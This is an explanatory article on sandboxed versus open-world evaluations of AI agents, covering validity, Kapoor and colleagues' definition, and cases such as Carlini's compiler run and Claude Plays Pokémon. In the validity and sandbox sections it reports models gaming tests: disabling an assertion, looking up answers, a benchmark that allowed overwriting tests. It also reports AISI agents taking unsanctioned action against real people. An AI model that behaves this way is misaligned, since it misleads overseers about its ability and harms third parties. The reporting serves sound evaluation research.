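# Sandboxed and Live AI Agent Evaluations: What a Sandboxed Run Shows About the Open World

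## Sandboxes, live deployments and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most tests of agents take place in a sandbox, an environment partly or fully cut off from real users, services and consequences. In a live deployment, the agent deals with real customers, platforms or money. Since early 2025, several groups have also run tests in which they give an agent one long, difficult task, step in when it gets stuck on something irrelevant, and afterwards closely review what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and their list includes some sandboxed runs. Researchers disagree about whether those runs belong on the list.

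Two runs from 2026 illustrate the disagreement. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run) on machines without internet access. Success depended on whether the compiler worked, which Carlini could check by having it build the core of the Linux operating system. In the other run, Kapoor and colleagues had a Claude agent write a simple iPhone app and submit it to Apple's App Store. That agent had to complete Apple's forms and wait for Apple's reviewers, who could have rejected the app. One question is whether the compiler run is an open-world evaluation in the same sense as the App Store run. Another is how much the compiler run shows about how an agent would fare among real companies and people. The two questions need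 separate answers because a run that isn't an open-world evaluation might still be good evidence of how an agent would fare in the open world.

### Basic terms

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent by passing its requests to tools, returning the results, and often storing notes from one session to the next. Carlini's scaffold was little more than a loop that started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results, and 95% after Anthropic fixed grading errors and moved to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic does not say how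 much of the gain came from each change.

The log (also transcript or trace) is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the log will contain that statement, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

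A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to every system and usually scored by a program. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of about 500 past bugs from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its change to the code makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task. The term comes from training, where a model that learns by trial and error may find an unintended way to earn a high reward, but finished models can do the same in evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs for cases. On one SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a check that stops the program when something is wrong. The model disabled the assertion and passed. Across 498 tasks, CAISI found five passes of roughly this type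 by o4-mini and none by four other models, so successful cheating on that benchmark was rare. CAISI considers a score obtained against the evaluator's intent misleading whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, gives the example that if a benchmark has low construct validity as a measure of intelligence, a high score on it may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem of this kind in τ-bench, where the agent works as a customer-service representative. Some customers want things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the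 booking alone. An agent that returns empty replies does this too, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. They distinguish task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question) from outcome validity (the grader passes the agent if and only if it solved the task). These τ-bench tasks lack task validity, because an agent can solve them by doing nothing. SWE-bench Verified has a problem with outcome validity, because a wrong fix can still pass the tests.

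External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Most tests stop the agent after a set time or number of steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), up to 50 million tokens. A test with a lower limit may correctly describe what the agent does within that limit but understate what it would do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

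Writers do not strictly separate construct validity from external validity. CAISI discusses reward hacking under external validity, while Kapoor and colleagues use construct validity for the gap between accuracy on sandboxed tasks and ability in the real world. Roughly, a score has a construct validity problem if it is wrong even about the setting being simulated, as the 38% on τ-bench is about service at the imaginary airline. The problem is one of external validity if the score is accurate for the test but wrong when applied to other conditions, as with the score under a token limit.

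### Four meanings of "sandboxed"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes software for building sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines sandboxes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour and classifies the isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host computer is protected, and what the agent can reach over the network. These are all properties of computers, but "sandboxed" has at least four meanings. Writers on evaluation also use it for settings in which programs play the roles of people, and for settings that an evaluator can wipe and restart.

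In software engineering, a sandbox usually means an environment that contains damage. AISI's evaluation software runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so whatever the agent breaks is inside. The sandbox may be a container, which separates programs that share one operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. Carlini used containers and tells readers not to run his loop on their actual machines. In one instance, Claude accidentally killed every process of the type that was running its loop, which ended its session.

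**A closed network or fixed information.** Carlini's agents had no internet access at any point. Partial access is also common. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. An agent without internet access can still see information it shouldn't. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks included the project's version history, so an agent could find later changes to the code offline. A benchmark run with internet access is still a benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with access so that agents could install what they needed, and it learned that other evaluators ran it offline only from logs they had posted.

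**Simulated people and services.** In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. Cybersecurity evaluators build "cyber ranges", simulated networks for the agent to attack. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains that evaluators use such substitutes because dealing with real people at the scale of an evaluation is expensive and slow. It treats the substitutes' faithfulness to the real setting as a separate validity problem. The compiler run is hard to classify here because writing a compiler to a specification requires no customer or reviewer, so there was nobody to simulate.

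**The evaluator can reset a sandbox between attempts.** Anthropic recommends starting each attempt from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Resetting is easy when the evaluator controls every system the agent uses. Kapoor and colleagues rehearsed the App Store run twice but stopped both times before submission to avoid filling Apple's review queue with tests.

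These properties often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them, but one can be present without the others. Kapoor and colleagues note that the App Store agent's virtual machine kept it isolated, yet from inside it the agent dealt with the real Apple. In a more alarming case in July 2026, AISI ran agents in isolated virtual machines against cyber ranges and left internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI also states that no agent escaped its sandbox. Both statements are true because the agents stayed inside their virtual machines and the network was open by design.

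| Run | Machine isolated? | Network closed? | People and services simulated? | Can the evaluator reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler (Carlini) | Yes, containers | Yes | No outside party in the task | Yes |
| App Store (Kapoor and colleagues) | Yes, virtual machine | No | No | The machine, but not Apple's review |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Yes, virtual machines | No | The intended target only | The range, but not actions outside it |

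A sandboxed test may have network access that the evaluator did not intend. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfiguration in tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, although the firm had intended to isolate them. When a test is described as sandboxed, someone therefore has to check the setup.

### Why evaluators use sandboxes

The most obvious reason to use a sandbox is safety. An agent that can run any code it likes can damage the evaluator's own systems, and AISI names such accidental damage as its main current concern. A sandbox also protects people outside the evaluation. Anthropic writes that monitoring an agent in live use gives better information about real behaviour, but that problems reach users before the developer knows about them.

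Sandboxes also make a test repeatable. Developers want to run thousands of tasks each time they change a product, and to compare this year's model with last year's on the same terms. Live websites make this difficult because they change. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, includes tasks on real sites, with graders that check for particular elements of a page. After the sites changed, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's Chrome browser section were broken, which lowered the leading open-source agent's measured performance on that section by 28 percentage points.

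A related reason is attribution, the ability to say what caused a result. Web agents run into CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) and limits on how often they may load a page, and a failure caused by either is weak evidence about the skill under test. Sandboxed runs can have this problem too. Anthropic warns that if several attempts fail because the test machine has too little memory, they are not independent evidence about the agent. Successes can be just as hard to attribute. Kapoor and colleagues concede that when an agent can use the internet, it is hard to tell whether it is competent at a type of task or looked up that particular instance.

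Evaluators also need to keep the answers out of the model's reach. Cybench is a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions. The solver has to find a secret string, and competitors have posted many of the solutions online. CAISI found three cases in its logs where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding such a post, and one where the older o3 did. CAISI also reports that scores fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked a single website that hosted many benchmarks. Newer models still look up answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and that the methods included searching online for answers. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear link, but researchers at Carnegie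 Mellon and Anthropic, who gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, found that more capable models generally cheated more.

Zhu and colleagues turned much of this experience into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they published in July 2025 after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. Three of its items concern the test environment. Evaluators should clear all data left over from one task before the next begins, fully isolate the agent from the answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark so that others can reproduce it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against relying on external websites that keep changing.

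Each item on the checklist addresses a failure found in a benchmark. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Even without the password, an agent could list and overwrite the files, so it could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. OSWorld's broken tasks show why the test environment should be frozen. When Zhu and colleagues applied the whole checklist to ten benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, refers readers to their paper for more on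 topics such as scaffolds and sandbox configuration.

A sandbox can also introduce errors absent from the real setting. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, one goal was to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents met this goal so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. The agents shared a network with the forbidden server and could contact it themselves, without tricking the application. Success rates dropped by 10% once the researchers fixed this.

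Isolating an agent from the internet also removes legitimate help. Most of the internet use in CAISI's logs was to install software, and on cybersecurity puzzles agents also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, much as a human expert might. Blocking all of this gives a cleaner score, but for an agent with fewer resources than it would have in real use. CAISI therefore decides how much access to allow by type of task, and accepts that for some tasks full internet access is the most realistic way to find the limit of a model's ability.

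The checklist is advice for benchmarks, which many groups run over several years to compare systems. Kapoor and colleagues want to know what an agent can do at its best, on a task they may run only once. They deliberately give up the frozen environment because they think standardisation is part of what keeps benchmarks from measuring the most advanced abilities. The two positions are closer than they look, and Sayash Kapoor is an author of both papers.

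## What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues published their definition as an essay in April 2026 and, with tighter wording, as a paper in May. They observe that evaluators need more laborious methods as models improve, and they arrange these methods in five levels, starting with the simplest. The first level is single questions with short answers, as in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The second is open-ended chat tests such as WildBench, which capture more nuance but involve only short interactions. The third is outcome-only agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which record whether an agent completed a task but not how. At the fourth level, evaluators also study the logs, as the research group METR does when it estimates how long a software task agents can handle. The fifth is open-world evaluations, in which evaluators run an agent on a few long tasks "in real-world settings"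 and qualitatively analyse what it did.

Since the upper levels run into each other, Kapoor and colleagues give five dimensions for telling them apart:

- Openness: does the evaluation take place in a deployment with live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks and involve many interdependent steps, or only minutes or hours?
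- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a set small enough for close inspection, or a large suite?
- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, or do they only set up the environment?
- Method of evaluation: does the result rest mainly on close analysis of logs, or on one average score across many runs?

No single dimension decides the matter. An evaluation counts as open-world if the overall pattern across the five is right.

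### How a pattern rule works

Under the pattern rule, the sandbox counts against the compiler run but doesn't disqualify it, as it would if openness were a necessary condition. The length of the task and the way Carlini studied it can make up for the sandbox. Many ordinary concepts work this way. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Board games, ball games and solitaire resemble one another in overlapping ways, but there is no one feature they all share.

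A pattern rule is harder to refute than a list of conditions. Someone who objects that the compiler run was sandboxed has not found a counterexample, because Kapoor and colleagues say so themselves. The objector has to argue that openness should count for more than it does, and the definition gives no figure to argue with. One way to make the rule precise would be to score an evaluation from 0 to 1 on each dimension, multiply each score *d* by a weight *w*, and require that

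*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄ + *w*₅*d*₅ ≥ *t*

for some threshold *t*. Kapoor and colleagues specify neither the weights nor the threshold, and they say that they leave the criteria flexible on purpose. The choice makes a large difference. As they describe the compiler run, it scores 0 on openness and 1 on everything else. With equal weights that is 4 out of 5. If openness weighs as much as the other four together, it is 4 out of 8.

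Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because the dimensions are not independent. An evaluator running one task has time to watch the agent, help it past a CAPTCHA and read the log, but can do little of this with 500 tasks. Choosing to run one task therefore goes a long way towards satisfying three of the five dimensions, while choosing a live setting satisfies one.

### Two borderline cases

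Kapoor and colleagues place GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, near the border between open-world evaluations and benchmarks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and has to produce something like a legal brief or a nursing care plan. It gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. The test excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

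The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks.

Professionals from the same occupation grade a public task by comparing the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI then turns the verdicts into a win rate. In the original tests, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI says in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it does not use the automated grader to replace experts because the grader is not yet as reliable.

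Most people now encounter GDPval in an automated form. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models a command line and a web browser, runs each of the 220 public tasks once, and has a panel of AI judges compare the results in pairs. It converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard with 1866, but the model in third place is only 10 points behind, well within the margin of error. Kapoor and colleagues consider the expert-graded version similar in structure to an open-world evaluation and the automated one closer to an outcome-only benchmark.

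The other case lies on the border between evaluating an agent and using one. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox web browser for security flaws. Kapoor and colleagues say that the main goal was to ship fixes, not to find out what the agent could do. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that evaluation was also part of the motive. An earlier Claude model had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and the team wanted a "harder and more realistic evaluation". They first collected past Firefox vulnerabilities, and Claude reproduced a high percentage of them. Some of these might have been in its training data, so the team then asked it to find new ones in the current version.

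That search turned into a collaboration with Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Anthropic's staff checked the early findings and filed them in Mozilla's public bug tracker, until Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk. They submitted 112 reports, and Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic also ran several hundred tests of whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks, in an environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Claude succeeded in two cases. The project therefore included a benchmark-like set of old problems, a live search, and a repeated sandbox test, and calling it a single evaluation of any kind hides the differences between them.

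Kapoor and colleagues would count a deployment of this sort only if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role. They do not state whether the Firefox work qualifies, and they leave it out of their survey. This requirement is stricter than the five dimensions, because a deployment without such documentation does not count, however open or complex it is.

### The cases side by side

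Kapoor and colleagues do not score individual cases. The grid below applies their wording to the published descriptions, and some entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Openness | Complexity and duration | Few tasks? | Human intervention | Close qualitative analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store run | Yes | Partly: 45 minutes of work, ten days of waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project Vend (Claude runs an office shop) | Yes | Yes: weeks | Yes | Unclear: "Monitoring" | Yes |
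| Claude Plays Pokémon | No | Yes: weeks for Claude, about 25 hours for a child | Yes | Conflicting accounts | Yes |
| C compiler | No | Yes: two weeks | Yes | Unclear: "Monitoring" | Yes, alongside automatic tests |
| GDPval, graded by experts | No | Partly: seven hours on average | No | No | Partly: of outputs, not logs |
| GDPval, graded automatically | No | Partly: the same tasks | No | No | No |
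| Firefox search | Partly: real maintainers, but staff filed the reports | Yes: two weeks | Yes | Partly: staff checked findings | Partly: a written account and a count of flaws |

Even the App Store run, which Kapoor and colleagues designed as an open-world evaluation, does not score a clear yes in every column. They deliberately chose a simple app, and most of the time went on waiting for Apple. The two GDPval rows differ only in the grading column. Expert grading brings GDPval slightly closer to the open-world end, but it is still a suite of hundreds of short, self-contained tasks with no intervention. This effect is smaller than Kapoor and colleagues' suggestion that a change of grading can move the same task from sandboxed to open-world. Grading would have to outweigh almost everything else to make GDPval open-world.

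### Changing one dimension at a time

Suppose an agent has ten minutes to change the delivery address on a real order at an online shop. Someone stands by in case of a CAPTCHA, and an expert reads the log afterwards. This task meets every criterion except length, so it meets as many as the compiler run, which lacks only openness. Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss such a case, but they would presumably exclude it, since "long-horizon" is the first word of their short definition. If so, they must give length more weight than openness, because they include the compiler run even though it isn't open.

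If Carlini's compiler task were run 200 times in the same sandbox and a program scored every compiler, the study would cost about $4 million, at roughly $20,000 a run. Nobody could closely read 200 logs of that length, and stepping in during every run would be impractical. The study would become a one-task benchmark, although the agent's situation within each run would be the same as before. Whether an evaluation is open-world therefore depends partly on what the evaluators do, and not only on what the agent faces. The benchmark would provide better evidence in one respect, because a success rate over 200 runs would show how reliably agents can write a compiler, which one run cannot.

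Conversely, an evaluator could take one of GDPval's weeks-long tasks, run it once, help the agent past irrelevant obstacles, and have an expert study the log. The evaluation would then match the compiler run on all five dimensions, even though the task would be no more open.

Replacing the App Store with a replica and a simulated reviewer would change only openness. The run would lose one point on a count of dimensions and might well keep its open-world label. But Kapoor and colleagues ran the live evaluation to see whether an agent could deal with a review system that they did not control. A replica would remove that system, and no amount of log analysis could compensate. The absence of live users matters much less when the question is whether agents can write a large program over two weeks. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which ability they are measuring, but they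 do not weight the dimensions by that ability.

### Where the definition and the examples conflict

The short definition requires "real-world tasks", while the longer one requires real-world settings, which is a different requirement. People write compilers in the real world, so the compiler run can meet the first requirement even though Carlini ran it in a sandbox. Claude Plays Pokémon does not clearly meet either. In the essay, Kapoor and colleagues concede that it was not a real-world deployment and describe its environment as relatively open compared with typical benchmarks. "Open" here seems to mean that the agent had many possible things to do, which is not what they mean by openness in the list of dimensions.

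The essay also treats sandboxing as a difference between open-world evaluations and the level just below them, agent benchmarks with log analysis. It describes those benchmarks as still confined to sandboxes and predefined tasks, and later says that open-world evaluations "sacrifice sandboxing and evaluator control" in return for better construct validity. The compiler run kept both, so this argument gives no reason to expect better construct validity from it.

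Sandboxed runs are not a small exception, as the survey of ten evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026 makes clear. Besides the Pokémon, compiler and Project Vend runs, it covers:

- AI Village, where several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity;
- a web browser that hundreds of agents wrote in a week for the software company Cursor;
- three tasks from a researcher's own job at the research group Epoch;
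- a design tool that OpenAI's Codex built in 25 hours;
- a reimplementation of Next.js, a framework for building websites;
- an attempt to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer;
- automated experiments to speed up the training of a small language model.

Openness is the first dimension on the list and the one the examples most often lack. Only AI Village, Project Vend and one of the Epoch tasks, which involved moving an article onto live websites, clearly required the agent to deal with live users or services. The other evaluations mostly involve building software or training models. Some of those agents may have had internet access, but their tasks did not depend on anyone's response.

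Human intervention raises a similar difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues justify including the Pokémon and compiler runs partly because both had human intervention, but their survey table lists the human role as "Setup-only" for Pokémon and "Monitoring" for the compiler. "Monitoring" might include stepping in, as it did in the App Store run, where the team checked on the agent daily. "Setup-only" is harder to explain, because the fourth dimension requires something beyond setting up the environment. The two could be reconciled if the dimension covers whether people *may* intervene and the table records what they did, but Kapoor and colleagues describe the runs as having had intervention, not as allowing it.

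The same entry, "Setup-only", appears for five of the ten evaluations: Pokémon, AI Village, the browser, the Epoch tasks and the design tool. If the table is right, Pokémon lacks two of the five dimensions instead of one, and half of the surveyed evaluations lack the fourth. This weakens the reason Kapoor and colleagues give for allowing Pokémon's first gap, but it does not prove that the runs are misclassified, because a rule based on the overall pattern can allow two gaps.

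A later study by much the same group helps show how they apply the definition in practice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents had a virtual machine with full web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both. The team intervened three times, and according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, its members spent over a hundred hours on the logs.

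The study fits four dimensions well and openness only in part, because the agents used live services but did not submit their work to a real conference. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately avoided real peer review, citing an experiment in which two committees at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. They still describe their design as having the limitations of open-world evaluations. They seem willing to give up some openness when the live institution would be a poor judge. This is a sensible use of a flexible definition, though the definition contains no such rule.

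### Limitations that the authors concede

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other groups can rarely reproduce an open-world evaluation exactly, and that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. With only a few runs, the difference between two runs of one agent may be larger than the difference between two agents. Long tests in general have this problem. *Transect* (2026), a paper on tracking what agents do in long evaluations, warns that evaluators can run only a few repetitions, so isolated anecdotes can distort their conclusions.

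A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts will sometimes succeed on its only attempt, and has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, where feasible, the success rate for a given budget or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Few evaluators could afford to repeat a $20,000 run often enough to estimate either.

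Judging the result takes a lot of experts' time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss important behaviour even with automated help. When people intervene in a run, it can be hard to separate what the agent achieved from the help it received. Nearly every evaluation in the survey lacked at least one of the things that would make these problems easier to assess: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability. Often the only account came from the people who had run the experiment.

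A sandbox removes some of these difficulties. A test on the open web may be easier a year later because more solutions have appeared online. With Carlini's offline task, another team could test a newer model under nearly the same conditions. The cost, the small number of runs and the need for expert judgement would remain.

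## Game-playing runs: Claude Plays Pokémon

Pokémon Red is a 1990s role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy. The player explores towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and the game ends with a series of fights against the strongest trainers. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the game on Twitch, a live-video site. This is the earliest of the runs that Kapoor and colleagues list as open-world evaluations, and probably the one that least resembles a real job.

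### The 2025 run

According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude received the pixels of the screen, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. It needed the memory because a long game produces far more text than a model can take in at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, while the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins. The 3.7 Sonnet result seems to come from internal testing, since Anthropic reported it on 24 February and a company post reproduced by Futurism describes a researcher trying a preview of the model the week before.

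David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who led the project, said in an interview for Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that Claude also had an overlay to help it interpret the screen and a way to read data from the game's memory in case it misread the pixel art. Hershey could have programmed a route through the game, but he thought this would only test whether Claude could follow instructions. There were several runs, with restarts in between. The help he described was built into the scaffold, and he mentioned no hints during play. His account fits the "Setup-only" entry in Kapoor and colleagues' survey better than the survey's statement that the run had human intervention.

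Nobody formally graded the Twitch stream. Anthropic's announcement had charted milestones in the game against the number of actions, but the stream showed the play itself, with a paragraph of Claude's reasoning before each move. Viewers could therefore see behavior that a chart of milestones would miss. In its third run, for example, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would take it out of Mt. Moon, a cave early in the story, and back to a Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had found the way through.

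Claude spent roughly 80 hours stuck in Mt. Moon. Kapoor and colleagues add that most children finish the whole game in around 25 hours, but their source, the website HowLongToBeat, collects completion times from players in general, so the figure isn't specific to children. The comparison also doesn't separate slow play from getting lost. A player who writes a paragraph before pressing a button will take a long time even when it knows the way. But Claude was also lost, and Hershey told Engadget that it could spend hours acting on a wrong guess, while earlier models would do so forever.

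### Later runs

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of the well-known contenders to finish. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming it playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Red. It completed the game on 2 May after 813 hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, explains that Zhang was still developing the scaffold during this run and modified it as difficulties arose. The final version used data from the game's memory to turn the screen into text. It also let the model call two specially prompted copies of itself, one to find paths and the other to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. A second run with this scaffold left unchanged took 406.5 hours.

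OpenAI's GPT-5 then finished Red in 6,470 steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that the run took about seven days, compared with more than 15 for the company's earlier model o3.

Claude took much longer to finish Red. The next four Claude models got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a post based on notes by a regular viewer of the stream. Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon without much trouble in late 2025, but then spent about four days circling a gym, looking for a way in. To enter, it had to cut down a tree that was visible on the screen. Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots.

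| Run | Help from the scaffold | Changes by the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshots, overlay, game data, navigation, notes | Restarts | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Screen as text, path and puzzle helpers | Repeated, during the run | Finished in 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | The final version of the same | None during the run | Finished in 406.5 hours |
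| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet's, with clearer maze tiles | A few since 3.7 Sonnet | Unfinished after 48,854 steps |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | Map that fills in as the model explores | Not stated | Finished in 9,454 steps, 108 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots, no maps or game data | Not stated | Finished |

### Why the runs don't rank the models

The differences between rows in the table are partly differences between scaffolds, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the famous runs used different games, scaffolds and criteria, which made it impossible to tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible for the success. Steps and hours are also unreliable units. A step is usually one turn by the model, which may contain one button press or several, and hours depend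 on how fast the model produces text.

Zhang's second run took half as long as the first. The finished scaffold is an obvious explanation, but the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the improvement is hard to attribute even within one project. Changing the scaffold during a run is a deeper problem. A developer who improves it whenever the agent gets stuck supplies some of the ability to recover from dead ends, which is one of the main things a long game could test. The second run is better evidence of the agent's own ability to recover, although the obstacles in the first run had already shaped its scaffold.

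Claude's scaffold was simpler and changed less, so *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* treats the Claude runs as a purer test of the model. Earlier Claude models had been stuck for months in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze where some floor tiles send the player spinning across the room. But by the time Opus 4.5 got through, the scaffold had changed to label those tiles as obstructions and wait for the spinning to stop before taking a screenshot. According to the post, this made the maze easier, though not trivial. Some of the apparent progress between Claude models may therefore come from the scaffold, and in late 2025 nobody had played the full game with all the models on the same scaffold.

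Karten and colleagues did hold the scaffold constant, but over a much shorter stretch of play. They had five models play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player and 18 minutes for their best speedrunner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always reached the gym, but took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Because one model's times can vary more than threefold on the same scaffold, a single run per model isn't enough to rank models that perform similarly.

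In *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026), a more recent comparison, three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue: Claude Opus 5 after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. Kimi K3 stalled near the start. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes at 60 frames a second, so the fastest model took about four times as long. Under the 2025 standard, which counted only whether a model reached the badge, the three models that reached it would have tied.

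### What the game shares with open-world tasks

A full game takes thousands of decisions, and an early mistake may matter days later. The agent also has to interpret a screen that wasn't designed for it, although this was less true of Gemini than of Claude because Gemini received the important information as text. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model did roughly as well when Zhang removed the images altogether for part of the first run. The Gemini runs are therefore poor evidence about vision, but they are good evidence about planning over several weeks.

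A model playing for days also depends on its own notes for memory, much as an agent on a long project does, and the notes can be wrong. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes an early trial in which a small model wrote down that all movement had failed. The model relied on this note over what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu also cites an Anthropic comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures.

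The game doesn't score each move, so the agent has to judge its own progress. But it awards badges in a largely fixed order, and Karten and colleagues divided even the opening of Emerald into 15 standard milestones, a kind of list that few real projects have.

### What the game lacks

Claude played Pokémon Red, a single-player game with fixed rules, whose characters repeat scripted lines and have no aims of their own. They can't adapt to the agent, change their minds, lose patience or try to cheat it in a way the programmers did not foresee. Karten and colleagues also test agents in competitive Pokémon battles, where each side hides its plans and the popular strategies keep shifting as players invent new ones. They run those matches on a separate server to avoid bothering human players, so the agents are still in a sandbox, but one with real opponents.

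Mistakes in the game also do little harm. Letting every Pokémon faint was a clever way out of Mt. Moon because the game returns a defeated player to a Pokémon Center. An agent that deliberately wrecked a customer's order to escape from a confusing form would show the same ingenuity, but its employer would object. The evaluator does pay for the run (Hu spent $73.50 to get Fable 5 just past the first badge), but nothing the agent does in the game can hurt a third party.

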